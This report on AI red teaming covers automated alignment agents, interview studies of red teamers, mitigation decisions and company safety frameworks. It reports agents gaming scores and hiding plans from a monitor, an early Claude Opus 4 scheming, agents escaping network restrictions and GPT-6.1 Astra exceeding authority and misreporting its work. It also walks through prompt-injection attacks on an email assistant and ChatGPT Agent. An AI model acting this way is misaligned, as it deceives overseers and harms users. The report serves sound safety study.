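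Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An automated monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could see the results and build on one another's methods.

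The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method had closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

If a model behaved safely 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks for each problem using a geometric mean, which is zero if any value is zero. A method that did not improve one of the benchmarks therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

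The researchers hid an additional benchmark from the agents to test whether the fixes carried over. The agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on this benchmark for all ten problems. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further test, another AI model invented new scenarios and questioned the repaired models over several turns. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every problem.

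When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This is some of the most direct evidence on training to the test, because the researchers deliberately changed the variety of tests. A company that measures its progress with a single set of red-team prompts risks the same result.

### Did the agents beat human researchers?

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results.

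The contest was uneven because the humans could not see how an idea had performed and revise it, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. As with the 20 versions of the email assistant, the top score out of so many is partly luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Researchers might have corrected this with a second attempt. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods and then refine what the agents find.

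The check on general abilities was also fairly loose, detecting only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The email assistant could become safer but more often ignore a customer's request for a two-sentence summary.

The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. Human developers could also rerun a test until it passes, so teams that agree on a pass mark should also agree on how many runs are allowed.

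In an early trial on a much more capable model, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent had chosen its methods using the same auditing tool that produced the score, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

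Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks can measure. They did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when the success of research is harder to judge, even agents that are not trying to sabotage the work may produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers may then wrongly conclude that a model is safe. A red team that discovers a new kind of failure would therefore have to turn it into a reliable set of tests before handing it to agents like these.

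## What red teamers say in interviews

A failure rate doesn't show whether the testers attacked as hard as they could or went easy because their manager asked them to, so someone has to ask them. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China who carry out red teaming or work closely with it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who design, build or reuse collections of red-team prompts.

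### Who took part

Ren and colleagues found their first participants through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to recommend others. Only two participants were women. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and nobody had more than four years.

| Role | People | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Red teamer employed by a technology company | 5 | Racial and religious bias, online shopping, social media |
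| Engineer who also red-teams | 3 | Geology and computer vision, fashion, psychological therapy |
| Product manager with red-teaming duties | 1 | School education |
| Outsourced red teamer | 2 | Whatever the client or project required |
| University researcher | 5 | No particular field |
| Outside expert on a government project | 1 | No particular field |

The researchers used the first two interviews to improve their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two coders then separately read five to ten transcripts and attached short labels (codes) to what participants had said. They discussed their disagreements and refined the codes, ending up with 266 in 31 categories. Finally, they looked for connections between the personal, organisational and technical influences on red teamers and the things red teamers do, such as choosing a strategy or judging a risk. The number of codes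 reflects how finely the researchers divided up the conversations, not how many people had the same experience.

Recruiting through recommendations can also bring in several people from one workplace. Two participants did the same job, tested for the same kinds of bias and worked on teams of the same size, so they may well have been colleagues.

Singh and colleagues recruited in a similar way but reached a more varied group, including staff of AI companies, academics, government specialists, contracted testers and community-college students. They held the interviews between August 2023 and May 2024. The public events were a red-teaming challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON, an event where invited experts tested for election misinformation, and a purple-teaming day in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma.

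### Late, or at the right time?

According to Ren and colleagues, red teaming often began after developers had built the software (11 participants) and occasionally just before public release (4). These counts need some care because a researcher who only studies finished models would start after development without having been brought in late. If the two groups don't overlap, they cover 15 people. The paper gives the total number of participants as 15 in some places and 17 in others, so at least three of the five university researchers would have to be among those 15.

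Most of the practitioners in Singh and colleagues' study thought it was good practice to red-team late, before release but after all other assessments were complete. Will Pearce, a security specialist, said that red teams are for problems a company's routine checks do not cover, so those checks should come first. Another practitioner wanted to wait until the product's use and context were clear. A third, who trained models, arranged red teaming only for major releases, because repeating it for every small change of settings would be expensive and would slow experiments.

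The two groups can both be right, because they were partly answering different questions. The Chinese red teamers described what happens when a late finding threatens a launch, while Pearce and others considered when a test gives the most useful evidence. The objection about cost has probably weakened since 2024, because developers can now use automated attackers such as GPT-Red to test versions that would not have justified a human exercise.

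One academic who audits algorithms thought that even a test of the finished product came too early to reveal much about its effects, because someone trying to break a product is not using it for daily tasks. He suggested an imaginative exercise before release, followed by a study of real users. Singh and colleagues criticise public red-teaming events for letting people evaluate only systems that companies have already built. They want the public to help shape systems still in development, an earlier role than most of their interviewees had in mind for red teams.

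### Pressure to let the defenders win

One of the outsourced testers told Ren and colleagues that his boss implied at the start of an exercise that the testers should not be too harsh. On the fifth day, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. The tester added that defenders usually outnumbered attackers in these exercises and that the red team felt the social pressure. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers.

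The other outsourced tester had worked on weather-prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors connected to the AI system and generated false reports of disasters. The team had made the reports entertaining, and the project's leaders at first thought they might help promote the product on social media. But the attack had also exposed a flaw in the system's basic design that the defenders could not repair. The leaders became furious and ordered the team to stop.

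Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance, meaning that people oppose or delay a change because a finding threatens the product's design, its schedule or someone's authority. They give sunk costs as one reason, which is consistent with the argument that late corrections meet more opposition. The tester's account fits this explanation, but the researchers did not report the leaders' side. The leaders could have had a legitimate reason to stop people from interfering with sensors or inventing disasters.

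Both stories come from testers who worked for outside companies. Ren and colleagues attribute the anger in the weather case to the client. Having a separate employer therefore did not protect these testers, perhaps because their firms wanted to keep their clients. Koivula and Tlaie warn about this dependence on fees and repeat contracts. If a company replaces its embedded red teamers with contractors, the contractors may face pressure from the client instead of from a manager.

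Internal red teamers described friction too. An engineer who tested a virtual fitting room for clothes and make-up said early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. But Apple's standards supported the red team's position, because the director could not launch in the App Store without meeting them.

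Low status may make the pressure harder to resist. In one participant's organisation, the red team consisted of four part-time interns. Another participant, who worked for an online retailer, said managers had gradually given the testing of AI-generated pornography to women after men objected or left. Ren and colleagues argue that companies often assign red teaming to people with little authority. They also describe red teams as consistently small, but their list of participants includes teams of 4 to 50 people. Red teamers were clearly outnumbered in the government project, but much less clearly so across the whole sample.

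The tester whose boss had hinted at a blue-team victory began using ChatGPT to rewrite false stories in many versions, which gave his team enough material to attack on a larger scale. He said the red team then started to lead the exercises. But 11 of the 15 participants had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools and still did not rely on those available, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their work.

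### What the testers may look for

A manager who wants few findings can give red teamers a narrow assignment, which has a similar effect to stopping the exercise. One participant tested a social media company's bot that comments on users' posts. Each of the four people in his group checked a different part of a list of banned keywords, and they discussed only those keywords. An outside expert testing a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms.

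A test like this can show whether a bot uses a forbidden word, but it can miss a scammer's link in an email summary, insults, false medical advice and leaked passwords. The testers might find these problems anyway, but nobody had asked them to, and their reports would have no obvious place for them.

Ren and colleagues connect these lists to what they call organisational mediocracy, in which a company corrects only the worst harms and aims to satisfy its regulator. The red teamer at the online retailer said her company did not want to be the least compliant in its industry but was content to be the second least, because regulators would probably pursue someone else and a safer product might be less pleasant to use. The lists partly reflect Chinese content regulation, so companies in other countries may not use them in this form.

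The same difficulty arises outside China. The DEF CON challenge gave participants 21 categories of harm. A practitioner in Singh and colleagues' study valued such lists because they help testers get started, but noticed that people fall back on them even when free to go beyond them. Other interviewees preferred open instructions, because a company's categories can impose its values on testers it recruited for their different views. One student at DEF CON, for example, asked about her small home town in India. The model replied with generalities, which exposed a gap in its knowledge that someone from elsewhere would probably not have found.

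Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who build red-team datasets define risk in ways that overlook the context, the type of interaction and the user. The dataset builders' professional backgrounds influenced whether they treated red teaming as open exploration or as a classification task. The researchers stress that a dataset of single prompts will miss harm that arises over several turns of a conversation or between languages and cultures.

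The Chinese interviews had similar results. When Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague, such as teenagers or people who easily believe others. Few had used research on actual users. An exception was a company that recruited unusually aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers. This gave the company a better idea of how hostile customers behave, but not vulnerable ones.

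### People who attack and also fix

Several of the Chinese participants both attacked systems and worked on the fixes, whereas Microsoft's red team leaves the fixes to product teams. One began his day by reading about new threats, then planned and ran attacks, wrote a report and sent suggested improvements to other departments. The engineer who tested the virtual fitting room divided up the attacks with her colleagues each morning, and after testing they worked out where and how to fix the problems. Ren and colleagues attribute the overlap partly to limited resources and partly to the need to keep adapting to generative AI.

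A tester who understands the repair can write a more useful report and may save the engineers days of searching. But a tester who proposed a filter for the email assistant has a reason to hope it works, and if that tester also has to test it, they may attack it only in the ways it was meant to stop. Ren and colleagues did not compare teams that combined proposing and testing fixes with teams that separated them. A company with few staff could still have one tester propose the fix and another attack it.

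### Does familiarity make attacks predictable?

Ren and colleagues warn that red teamers who work closely with developers become less creative. They call it organisational inertia when a red team finds few problems because of how its work is organised, even though the system may still be unsafe. They argue that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and miss the ones the developers overlooked.

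The claim rests mainly on one quotation, from a participant listed as a university researcher. He said red teamers who know how a model was trained end up "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". The paper doesn't make clear whether he had seen this happen inside a company or was predicting it.

Ren and colleagues report a related case from the outside expert on the government chatbot. His manager told the testers to use their imagination, assuming that engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. This steered the testers away from old attacks, which is a different problem from running out of ideas. If the manager's assumption was wrong, a known weakness would have stayed in place.

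Singh and colleagues provide some independent support. Practitioners in their study said that testers need to know how developers build and use a model in order to know where to begin. But familiarity can also make testers complacent and focus them on known kinds of failure. Singh and colleagues do not report how many interviewees held this view. They also combine it with Zenko's advice about staying both inside and outside an organisation, so part of the agreement comes from a shared source.

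Inside knowledge can also help, as METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring showed. Familiarity probably makes some faults easier to find and others harder, and interviews cannot show which effect is larger. A company could test this by asking two similar groups to attack the same product, one after a month with its developers and the other with only the public documentation. It could then compare the kinds of failure each group found.

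The warning is in tension with Ren and colleagues' main recommendation to embed red teaming throughout development. A red teamer who joins at the start will spend far longer with the developers than one who joins just before launch, and will learn far more about how they think.

Ren and colleagues suggest countering inertia by inviting people from outside the organisation and by using catalogues of known risks to reveal gaps in the testing. Outside testers can work alongside embedded ones. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that defenders who see a catalogue early strengthen the system against everything in it, which makes the red team's attacks seem less impressive. This is still good for customers, provided the defences also stop variations of the listed attacks. It is a problem mainly if managers judge the red team by how many successful attacks it reports.

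### Who hears what became of a finding

Several of the red teamers Singh and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies made good use of their results. Pearce said red teaming could be a waste of time if developers had no process for acting on the results. An academic who had taken part in an exercise heard that the developers might use the testers' prompts to update their safety filters, and the company's content policy also seemed open to change. He never learned whether either had changed. Singh and colleagues report that companies rarely told consultants what they had done about a problem.

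A company may act on a tester's report without telling the tester. OpenAI strengthened its defences after some outside testers' reports, and those testers might still not have heard about it. But a tester who gets no feedback can't check whether the developers understood the report, or object to a fix that solves the wrong problem. Finding out whether the companies acted on the reports would take an inspection like the Pentagon's audits.

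Confidentiality agreements can discourage testers from reporting problems to the company. Contracted testers often withheld safety issues because they might want to discuss them publicly later, and feared that doing so after reporting them would break the agreement. The company wanted confidentiality so that it could safely share unfinished models, but it may have lost some of the findings it was paying for. A written rule on when testers may publish could reduce the incentive to withhold findings.

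Even when a report reaches the right people, one example is rarely enough to change a policy. A practitioner whose company had enlisted him in red teaming said that colleagues look for similar cases and a pattern, then check whether it matches a harm the company already recognises. If it doesn't, they have to define a new category, which he called an "excruciatingly long" process. The company then has to measure the problem, he said, and whatever it chooses to measure first delays work on everything else.

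The people who understand a failure may also lack the authority to prevent it. The practitioner who trained models could change their data and training goals, but not how customers adapted or used them. She thought the developers knew how to reduce harm, but the people who deployed the product had the power to do it. For the email assistant, the red teamer would need to reach the engineers who control the mailbox permissions, and an introduction from the training team might not be enough.

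### Would an earlier start relieve the pressure?

An interview can show that a kind of pressure exists and how it works. The outsourced tester's account, if accurate, shows that a manager can weaken an exercise with a hint that leaves no written record. A company that knows this can make it easier for testers to report such hints to someone other than their boss.

Seventeen interviews cannot show how common it is for red teamers to join after the software is built. Eleven of the participants (about 65%) did, but that share cannot be generalized to Chinese companies, let alone companies elsewhere. People with a grievance may have been keener to talk, while those who signed strict confidentiality agreements may have declined. Participants may also have left out managers who encouraged their red teams, because smooth exercises are less memorable.

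The interviews are even weaker evidence that an earlier start would help, because Ren and colleagues did not compare these red teamers with a group that had joined at the design stage. Their recommendation is a reasonable inference from what participants said about late findings, but its value depends on which cause of the pressure matters most. If managers resist because a correction would undo months of work, an earlier finding should meet less resistance. But if the exercise began a year earlier, six junior testers would still face seventeen senior engineers, a keyword list would be just as narrow, and a client who wants a clean report would probably still want one.

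One participant's experience suggests that early advice can also miss problems. He worked on an AI therapy product whose developers consulted psychologists at the mock-up stage and again during testing. The psychologists did not know how people would respond to a machine, and they recommended established questionnaires, which work well when a person administers them. Users became impatient or confused when an AI asked the same questions, and the team had to shorten the questionnaires.

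## Who agrees the mitigations: written rules and reported cases

Several red teamers in these interviews never learned what a company had decided about their findings. The largest developers have published rules on who may release a model that could cause a catastrophe, and a few individual decisions have become public. Most findings involve far more ordinary problems, like the scammer's link in the email assistant.

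### From a finding to a decision

Suppose a red teamer reports, three weeks before launch, that a hidden instruction can put a scammer's link into a summary. A colleague should first try to reproduce the failure in a fresh test mailbox, so the report needs the exact message, the number of attempts, and the versions of the model and the filter. If the link doesn't appear again, the team should not close the report straight away, because the model may respond differently on the next attempt, or an engineer may have changed the filter without knowing that this would affect the result.

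The red teamer and the product manager then rate the severity, which depends on how badly the failure could hurt a customer, how many customers an attacker could reach, and how much effort the attack takes. This attack could cost a customer their savings, and anyone with an email account can attempt it, so it is severe even if it works only once in forty tries. The red teamer may be tempted to rate it high, because serious findings justify the team's budget, and the manager may be tempted to rate it low. A written scale with examples reduces disagreement, and a security specialist from another product could settle any that remains.

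Engineers next look for the faulty component by checking one part of the product at a time.

| Check | Result in this example | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Give the message directly to the model, without the mail software | The model still repeats the link | The model treats text inside a message as an instruction |
| Read what the filter passed to the model | The hidden text is still there | The filter ignores text that a customer cannot see |
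| Open the summary in a real mailbox | The link is clickable | The screen treats everything the model writes as safe |

All three parts contributed, so each group of engineers may wait for the others to act. One person therefore has to own the finding, with a deadline and enough authority to get any of the three parts changed. The Pentagon's auditors reported that its red teams lacked such an owner. A red teamer is usually a poor choice because red teamers can't assign work to engineers.

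The owner can then compare the possible fixes. In the invented figures below, the attack succeeded on 20 of 200 messages before any change.

| Fix | Time needed | Successful attacks in 200 new attempts | Harmless summaries made worse, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore such instructions | 3 weeks | 8 | 6 |
| Remove invisible text from incoming mail | 4 days | 14 | 1 |
| Remove all links from summaries | 1 day | 0 | 60 |
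| Remove invisible text, and show only links to sites the customer already uses | 5 days | 2 | 12 |

Removing all links prevents every attack, but it makes nearly a third of harmless summaries less useful. Retraining would take the three weeks before launch and leave no time to test the result. The fourth option looks like a reasonable compromise, though someone still has to weigh two successful attacks against twelve annoyed customers. The red team can count the successful attacks, but it has no special knowledge of how much annoying those customers matters.

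A mitigation can also have running costs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A product manager would notice that expense every month, and so would still be tempted to weaken the mitigation after launch.

After the fix, someone who did not design it should try the original message, new variations and the harmless messages. If two attacks in 200 still succeed, the company has to accept the remaining risk or refuse to ship. Whoever accepts it should sign a short record of what can still go wrong, what evidence they relied on and what would reopen the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar rule for severe risks, under which OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that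 justification. For the email assistant, one such condition would be a new feature that lets it send messages, because a hidden instruction could then do much more than display a link.

### Where a red team could block a release

The red team advises at most of these steps. It can propose a severity rating, help find the faulty component and predict how an attacker would get around each fix. A company could let it do more at two steps.

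At the retest, the red team could refuse to mark a finding as fixed. Just before launch, it could also hold the release until a named senior person has read the finding and made a decision. That person could lift the hold only in writing. A veto would be stronger, because nobody could overrule the red team.

The case for a veto is that managers can easily ignore advice, especially from junior staff. The outsourced testers in Ren and colleagues' interviews could not count on being allowed to finish an exercise. But a red team mainly sees the harm a product might do, knows little about the benefits, and loses nothing from a delay, so it might block too much. A veto would also give managers a stronger reason to control the red team by narrowing its assignments or choosing compliant members. A hold avoids some of these problems, and the written decision makes it harder for a senior person to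 claim later that nobody had warned them.

A hold before launch does not help when a model causes trouble during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Staff may have needed that time to understand the alert. Letting the person on duty pause a run before investigating would speed up the response, but false alarms would cause some expensive interruptions.

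### The rules at four companies

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which safeguards each severe risk requires and who decides. The main ones are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

| Company and version | Who prepares the case or recommends | Who decides | Who can question the decision |
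|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | The company's leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Internal specialists, with comments from other staff and usually from outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which see the decision and the internal comments |
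| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | The developers, who write a safety case | An internal governance body | Little outside accountability, according to one critic |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Staff who assess the model and its mitigations | Executive officers or their delegates, under the 2025 edition | The framework has a section on oversight and reporting channels |

At all four companies, executives or an internal body make the decision, and the red team's results are part of the evidence they consider.

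At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations can range from approving a deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections, but the leadership can reject them. An appendix to the *Preparedness Framework* makes the chief executive, or a person they designate, responsible for accepting residual risk, and allows the board to reverse a decision. A red teamer who disagrees with a product group would therefore have to persuade the advisory group, which would then have to persuade the chief executive.

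Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this framework. In November, OpenAI described a safety review at every stage from research to release, but said only that the advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions. The wording allows some models to advance without the group's involvement.

One rule in the framework looks like an automatic block. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked category, such as cyberattacks, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. It nevertheless released the model, with stronger safeguards. This doesn't necessarily break the rule, since development can continue once OpenAI has specified such safeguards. But OpenAI both sets the standard and judges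 whether its model meets it, so the block depends on the company's own judgement.

Anthropic also used to have a firmer rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises delays only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

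The change affects how much a red team's finding can achieve. Anthropic may judge that a model poses a high risk but adds little to the risk competitors' models already create. When that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that appoints some of the directors), as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

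Anthropic describes more ways for staff to object than the other companies do. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, one of the possible recipients must be a board member. The company also shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, and pays an outside organisation about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures.

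These channels are for breaches of the rules. A tester who thinks the executives followed every procedure but misjudged the danger has no separate appeal, although the tester's written comments on a risk report reach the board and the trust. The annual check does not settle such disputes either, because it covers only procedure. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months instead of with each model, so a dispute over a particular release candidate may end before the next report appears.

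Google DeepMind bases these decisions on safety cases. In February, Google DeepMind (2025) said that the "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews each case and that a model becomes generally available only if that body approves. In September, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models with certain dangerous capabilities. The company also began to describe making explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

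According to Google (2026), the Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases. A forum can include people with no stake in the launch date, but it can also spread responsibility so widely that no single person has accepted the risk. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement, but calls its new governance section thin and criticises the company's reliance on its own judgement.

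Microsoft's 2025 edition set an unusually specific test for deploying a model. Staff had to argue that mitigations had reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk, and that the company could deploy the model securely. Executive officers or their delegates then approved or rejected the recommendation. The 2026 edition has a section on "risk-informed" deployment decisions.

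### Most findings fall below the threshold

None of these frameworks would normally apply to the scammer's link. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold that includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A scammer who used the email assistant to steal $2,000 from each of 10,000 customers would take $20 million, one-fiftieth of the lower financial threshold.

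Developers handle such problems under other rules. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal effects. Google reviews applications separately from the models inside them, so the email assistant would need its own launch review even if its model had already passed one. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process that checks whether a team has addressed the risks before release. The company has also reworked its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules behind that process.

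The published descriptions of these ordinary reviews are much less detailed than the safety frameworks. An embedded red teamer could know who would decide about a model that helps to make biological weapons, but not who can overrule the product manager about a link. A company can fix this fairly easily by naming who may accept the residual risk at each level of severity. The product manager might accept minor annoyances, the head of the division anything that could cost customers money, and the chief executive anything that could injure them.

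### Problems that developers fixed

The best-known case of an outside tester opposing a release concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched in May 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found more scheming in an early version than in any model it had studied before, and advised against releasing that version "either internally or externally". In Apollo's tests, the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

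Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. Its own staff had noticed that early versions were far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever sets up the model for a particular use. They traced part of the problem to a set of training examples they had accidentally left out. After further training, the model did much better in Anthropic's tests with similar prompts, and the company released the final version.

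This case covers most of the steps from finding to decision. The testers reported a severe failure, and the developers reproduced it, found a probable cause, made a fix and retested. But Apollo's published assessment covers only the early version, so the evidence that the fix worked comes from Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. Apollo could give advice but could not block the release. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that advice, though it did so once it could also report a solution.

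In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws at first seemed useless because other protections blocked their use. CAISI's testers then combined them with a hidden instruction to the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

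This finding might well have stalled when its severity was rated. If the testers had reported the two flaws separately, an engineer could have replied, correctly, that neither did any harm on its own. They made the danger clear by building the whole attack, which took expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI.

The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI's responses included engineering fixes, changes to how it enforces its policies and new training for the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. OpenAI had given the testers information that customers don't have, such as the reasoning of its safety monitors.

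Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found a general method for getting past the company's classifiers. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to remove the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that particular attack. Late findings supposedly rarely lead to such thorough fixes, but this testing lasted many months and covered early versions of the safeguards, so it was not a last-minute check.

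### When developers overruled their testers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them far too readily. In its account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off before the release. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

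The testers had only an impression to set against the trial results that supported launching, because the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI later decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative. A hold would suit such cases because it would give testers a few days to turn an uneasy feeling into examples that others can check.

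Lack of time for testing was already a complaint when GPT-4o launched in May 2024. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024) reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the team had completed them, but that this was not the best way to work.

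Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given testers about six months for GPT-4 but now gave some only days. The article drew on eight people familiar with the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

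A shorter test isn't always a worse one, because an automated attacker can try in an afternoon what once took a group of people several weeks. But automation doesn't shorten the later steps as much, since people still have to judge severity, argue about fixes and retest. A finding on the last day leaves them no time for any of this, and if the launch date is already fixed, they can realistically only accept the risk.

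### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October 2026. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less help from people. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it after internal tests.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests revealed two main problems: the model went beyond what the user had authorised without checking back, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

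The same model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its limits. This resembles over-refusal. An email assistant that asks permission before every action is safe but tiresome, while one that never asks may delete the wrong folder to finish tidying the mailbox. Developers who train a model not to give up too early may also teach it to ignore some obstacles that are there for a reason. OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the decline.

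This is the clearest public example of a developer refusing to accept a residual risk, but it also shows how little outsiders learn about such a decision. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. The reports also omit the scores, the pass marks, and the names of those who recommended and made the decision.

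It is also unclear which rule applied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement), which do not include overstepping instructions or misreporting work. But it requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses models with High cyber capabilities internally on a large scale. The company might have applied that requirement, or its executives might simply have decided that the model was not good enough.

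OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that month. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had just paused much of the work on its most capable models after the incident of 20 September. Another model that often exceeded its authority could have badly damaged the company's reputation. Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute had also found the released GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The same test results might have led to a different decision a year earlier.

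### How these cases became public

Anthropic chose to publish Apollo's advice, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with descriptions of their work with the government institutes. Jain spoke to the Wall Street Journal about GPT-6.1 Astra. The reports of shortened testing relied instead on people who told journalists what they had seen at OpenAI.

A company is most likely to describe a problem after solving it, or when a decision makes the company look responsible. It may also publish an embarrassing account if millions of users have already noticed the failure, as they had with the flattering version of GPT-4o. People who talk to journalists in secret usually believe that something has gone badly wrong. Even together, these accounts don't give a balanced picture, because both leave out the routine cases in which an engineer fixes a finding, a manager accepts a risk without much thought, or a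 launch slips by two weeks without an announcement.

Suppose a company dealt with 400 serious findings in a year, fixed 300, accepted the risk from 90 and delayed a release over 10. If it published five of the fixes and a former employee leaked two of the accepted risks, outsiders would know of seven decisions. They could not infer from these seven that the company fixed three-quarters of its serious findings. They also could not tell whether embedded red teams get more fixes than central ones, because published cases rarely describe which kind of team did the testing.

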